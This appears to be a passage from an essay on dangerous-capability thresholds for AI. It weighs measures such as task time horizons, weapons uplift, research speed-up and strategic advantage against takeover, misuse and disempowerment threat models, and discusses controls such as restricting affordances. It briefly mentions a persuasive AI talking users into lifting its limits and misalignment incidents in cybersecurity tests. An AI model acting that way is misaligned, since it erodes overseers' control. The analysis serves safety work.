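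Stix and colleagues therefore suggest controlling the conditions in which the system is deployed. Operators would first determine whether it will be used in a high-stakes setting, such as critical infrastructure, the armed forces or AI research. They would then consider what each affordance makes possible, remove the unnecessary ones and restrict permissions to the minimum the task requires. For example, an agent that summarises maintenance records for a power company needs to read the records but not to send commands to the grid.

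This approach has a practical advantage over capability thresholds, because an operator can list an agent's permissions without knowing how capable the agent is. But operators have to keep the limits in place despite commercial pressure to give AI more access, and a persuasive system might talk users into lifting them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They expect that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough capability and access to cause loss of control if something went wrong.

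### One model under each measure

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Evidence about the abilities of either therefore applies to both. Before the release, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

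The best evidence on chemical and biological weapons is about the previous model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. The card also raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

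| Measure | A plausible dangerous threshold | Evidence | Has Mythos 5.2 crossed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Leading models were near or past this level in 2025 | Almost certainly |
| Task skill | A 50% time horizon of 40 hours | A conversion from benchmark scores gave September's best model 26.7 hours at 80% success, which implies a longer horizon at 50% | Probably, on self-contained software tasks |
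| Help with known weapons | Significant help for people with basic training | Mythos 5.1 had already reached it | Almost certainly |
| Help with novel weapons | Replacing leading specialists | Mythos 5.1 fell short, with some uncertainty | Probably not |
| Research speed-up | Progress twice as fast because of AI | Anthropic expects its research to meet this test, but says this model has not | Uncertain |
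| Economic output | Ability to automate 20% of cognitive work | Fable 5.2 did not meet Epoch's standard for employees | Probably not |
| Physical control | Keeping its own hardware running without people | It has designed three working electronic devices, but people still run the chip factories and power stations | No |
| Power over outcomes | Causing severe harm that people could not stop | People control its access, and Anthropic rated the previous model's misalignment risk as low | Probably not |
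| Strategic advantage | Defeating the best human groups, who have their own AI | Nobody has run a suitable test | Unknown, but nothing suggests it has |

These answers call for different responses. The evidence on known weapons justifies strong safeguards now. Fable 5.2 has the same absolute capabilities as Mythos 5.2, but it should give an attacker much less help as long as its safeguards hold.

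Whether the threshold for research has been met depends on whether one is assessing a model or a company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's documents on this point. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told US securities regulators that it had determined the threshold was met, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

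It was hard to tell whether even earlier models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures in the private version. In its *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. Cotra read METR's later study of Anthropic as evidence that the company had crossed it by November.

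*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range in METR's study as roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company's models now gain 18 points a year on some index, would have gained 8 without AI's help, and gained 10 a year over a long earlier period without such help. Progress is then 2.25 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, but only 1.8 times as fast as in the earlier period. Anthropic's rule requires a doubling on both comparisons, so this company would not meet it.

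### From a work week to a work year

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of one work week, or 40 hours, and horizons double every 3.6 months, halfway between METR's two recent estimates. A work year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long. Since

log₂(2,000 / 40) ≈ 5.64,

reaching it takes 5.64 doublings, or about 20 months. If the starting point were December 2026, the date would be August 2028. Changing one assumption at a time moves it considerably.

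| Assumption | Months until a one-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 20 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 17 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 24 |
| Doubling every 7 months, the older trend | 40 |
| True horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter at the start | 16 or 25 |
| 80% success | 29 |
| 99% success | 48 |
| Everyday work, with horizons 33 times shorter than on benchmarks | 39 |

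The rows for 80% and 99% use the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example and assume that all horizons grow at the same rate, though they may not. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noticed that 80% horizons had recently grown more slowly than 50% horizons. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers could not keep increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning so quickly. The factor of 33 comes from Naam's comparison of benchmark estimates with OpenAI's internal results at 80% success, so it is only a rough guide here.

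The calculation gives dates for tasks that would take one skilled person a year, in fields where a computer can usually check the answer, not dates for takeover. It leaves out whether the system has money or access, and whether anyone is trying to stop it. A takeover might need the equivalent of thousands of people working for years with very few mistakes. But a horizon shorter than a year might be enough if many copies could divide the work, or if people had already given AI control of something important.

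The link between horizons and effects on the world is uncertain even for research, where the evidence is best. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models would reach horizons of about six months before they doubled the speed of an AI company's research and development. METR estimated a doubling of progress at Anthropic in October 2026, when estimated horizons were still well short of six months. Anyone using a six-month horizon as the warning sign for this effect would have been warned too late.

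### Two forecasts twenty years apart

Published forecasts differ far more than the dates in that table do. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. Its forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported median dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters.

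Part of this gap exists because the groups were asked different questions. The institute's milestone was AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could replace the best AI researchers years before it met that definition, because falling short in a single occupation, such as diplomacy or psychotherapy, would delay the milestone.

The institute's dates are also conditional on the milestone arriving this century. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't, a median of 2047 means a 50% chance by 2047 within the remaining 80%, or 40% overall, so the forecaster's unconditional median would be later than 2047. The AI Futures Project's main forecast is instead conditional on nobody slowing development much. Someone who expected strict regulation could accept that forecast and still expect the milestone much later.

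Timing also explains some of the difference. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR studied Anthropic. The AI Futures Project said it moved its dates earlier mainly because of an estimate of AI's effect on one company's research. A new poll might produce earlier dates too.

But the groups also seem to disagree about the facts. If AI beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, it would already exceed 90th-percentile professionals in most occupations. The panel's median could then be right only if AI took about 20 more years to do the same in the last few occupations. More likely, many panel members expect slower progress, especially on work that is hard to check.

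Neither group forecast when AI would gain power. Someone who accepts the 2027 date still has to show what automated researchers in a data centre could do to people who controlled the electricity. The 2047 date doesn't mean that catastrophe is at least 20 years away, because a biological attack might need an AI that is expert in only one occupation.

### Alarms that come early, late or never

Alarms based on test scores tend to come too early for takeover, because a model can pass a test years before anyone gives it the access or authority to act on the same skill. How much that matters depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose an unnecessary precaution does 1 unit of harm and failing to take a necessary one does 50. The precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, so the alarms could be worth heeding even if most were false. However, after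 many false alarms, people may start to ignore them or raise the threshold.

A benchmark trend also shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. According to Zinner, Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August, so they no longer gave any signal. That is one reason for Anthropic to look at the speed of progress across models, which has no maximum score.

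A threshold based on economic growth may instead be crossed too late, because the point of no return could come before growth picks up. If growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, which Trammell thinks is about as likely as not, a threshold set there would never give a warning. Falling growth would not be reassuring either, because it could result from a political crisis that AI helped cause.

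Strategic advantage is closest to what a takeover argument is about, but nobody can measure it in advance for a real conflict. Operators can partly compensate by limiting a model's affordances before they know how strong it is. For example, they can measure how long it would take to revoke an agent's access, even if they can't measure how well the agent would resist.

### Which measure suits which argument

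Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish several routes to catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own, and a gradual transfer of authority to AI. An argument about each route needs its own measures.

For misuse, the most useful measure is how much more harm attackers could do with a model than without it. A model can be dangerous in this way without having goals of its own or an advantage over humanity, because it only has to do what its user intends. The measured increase depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes that attackers otherwise have only the AI of 2023, while OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the tools of 2021. A new model may help attackers enormously compared with those baselines, but add little for someone who can already download another model nearly as good. An older baseline is better for judging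 how dangerous the world has become, while a current one is better for judging what withholding one model would achieve.

Arguments about AI-driven research need a measure of research speed-up, but a high value does not show what will happen next. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a dispute between observers who expect a path to fully automated research and others who see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the forecast that AI will soon automate AI research from the forecast that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

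The second forecast depends on a loop with three links. Better models must supply more research labour, the extra labour must increase total research effort even when computing power for experiments is limited, and the extra effort must produce better models. Davidson thinks METR's study is strong evidence for the first link. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. He sees some evidence that the third is stronger than he had thought. He therefore moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards runaway acceleration. Cotra calculates that if acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A threshold based on speed-up alone can't show whether acceleration will compound, so evaluators would also have to measure how much each link weakens as research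 gets faster.

Low task scores can help rule out the danger of takeover, but if scores are high, evaluators also need to know the system's affordances and strategic advantage. Physical control matters if the system would have to survive without human workers. Anthropic's sabotage threshold fits the takeover argument better than its research threshold because it accounts for how much people rely on a system and what they let it access.

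Gradual loss of influence does not fit any of Anthropic's four thresholds, and Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their classification because it is so uncertain. Economic output is a partial guide, since it shows roughly how much work people have handed over. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the system. How often people overrule AI advice and how well they manage without it are better guides. The operators of System B, which runs a region's payments, logistics and factories, could track their dependence by switching to a backup for a week each year. If each year's exercise went worse than the last, they would be losing the ability to take back control, even if B's exam scores had not changed.
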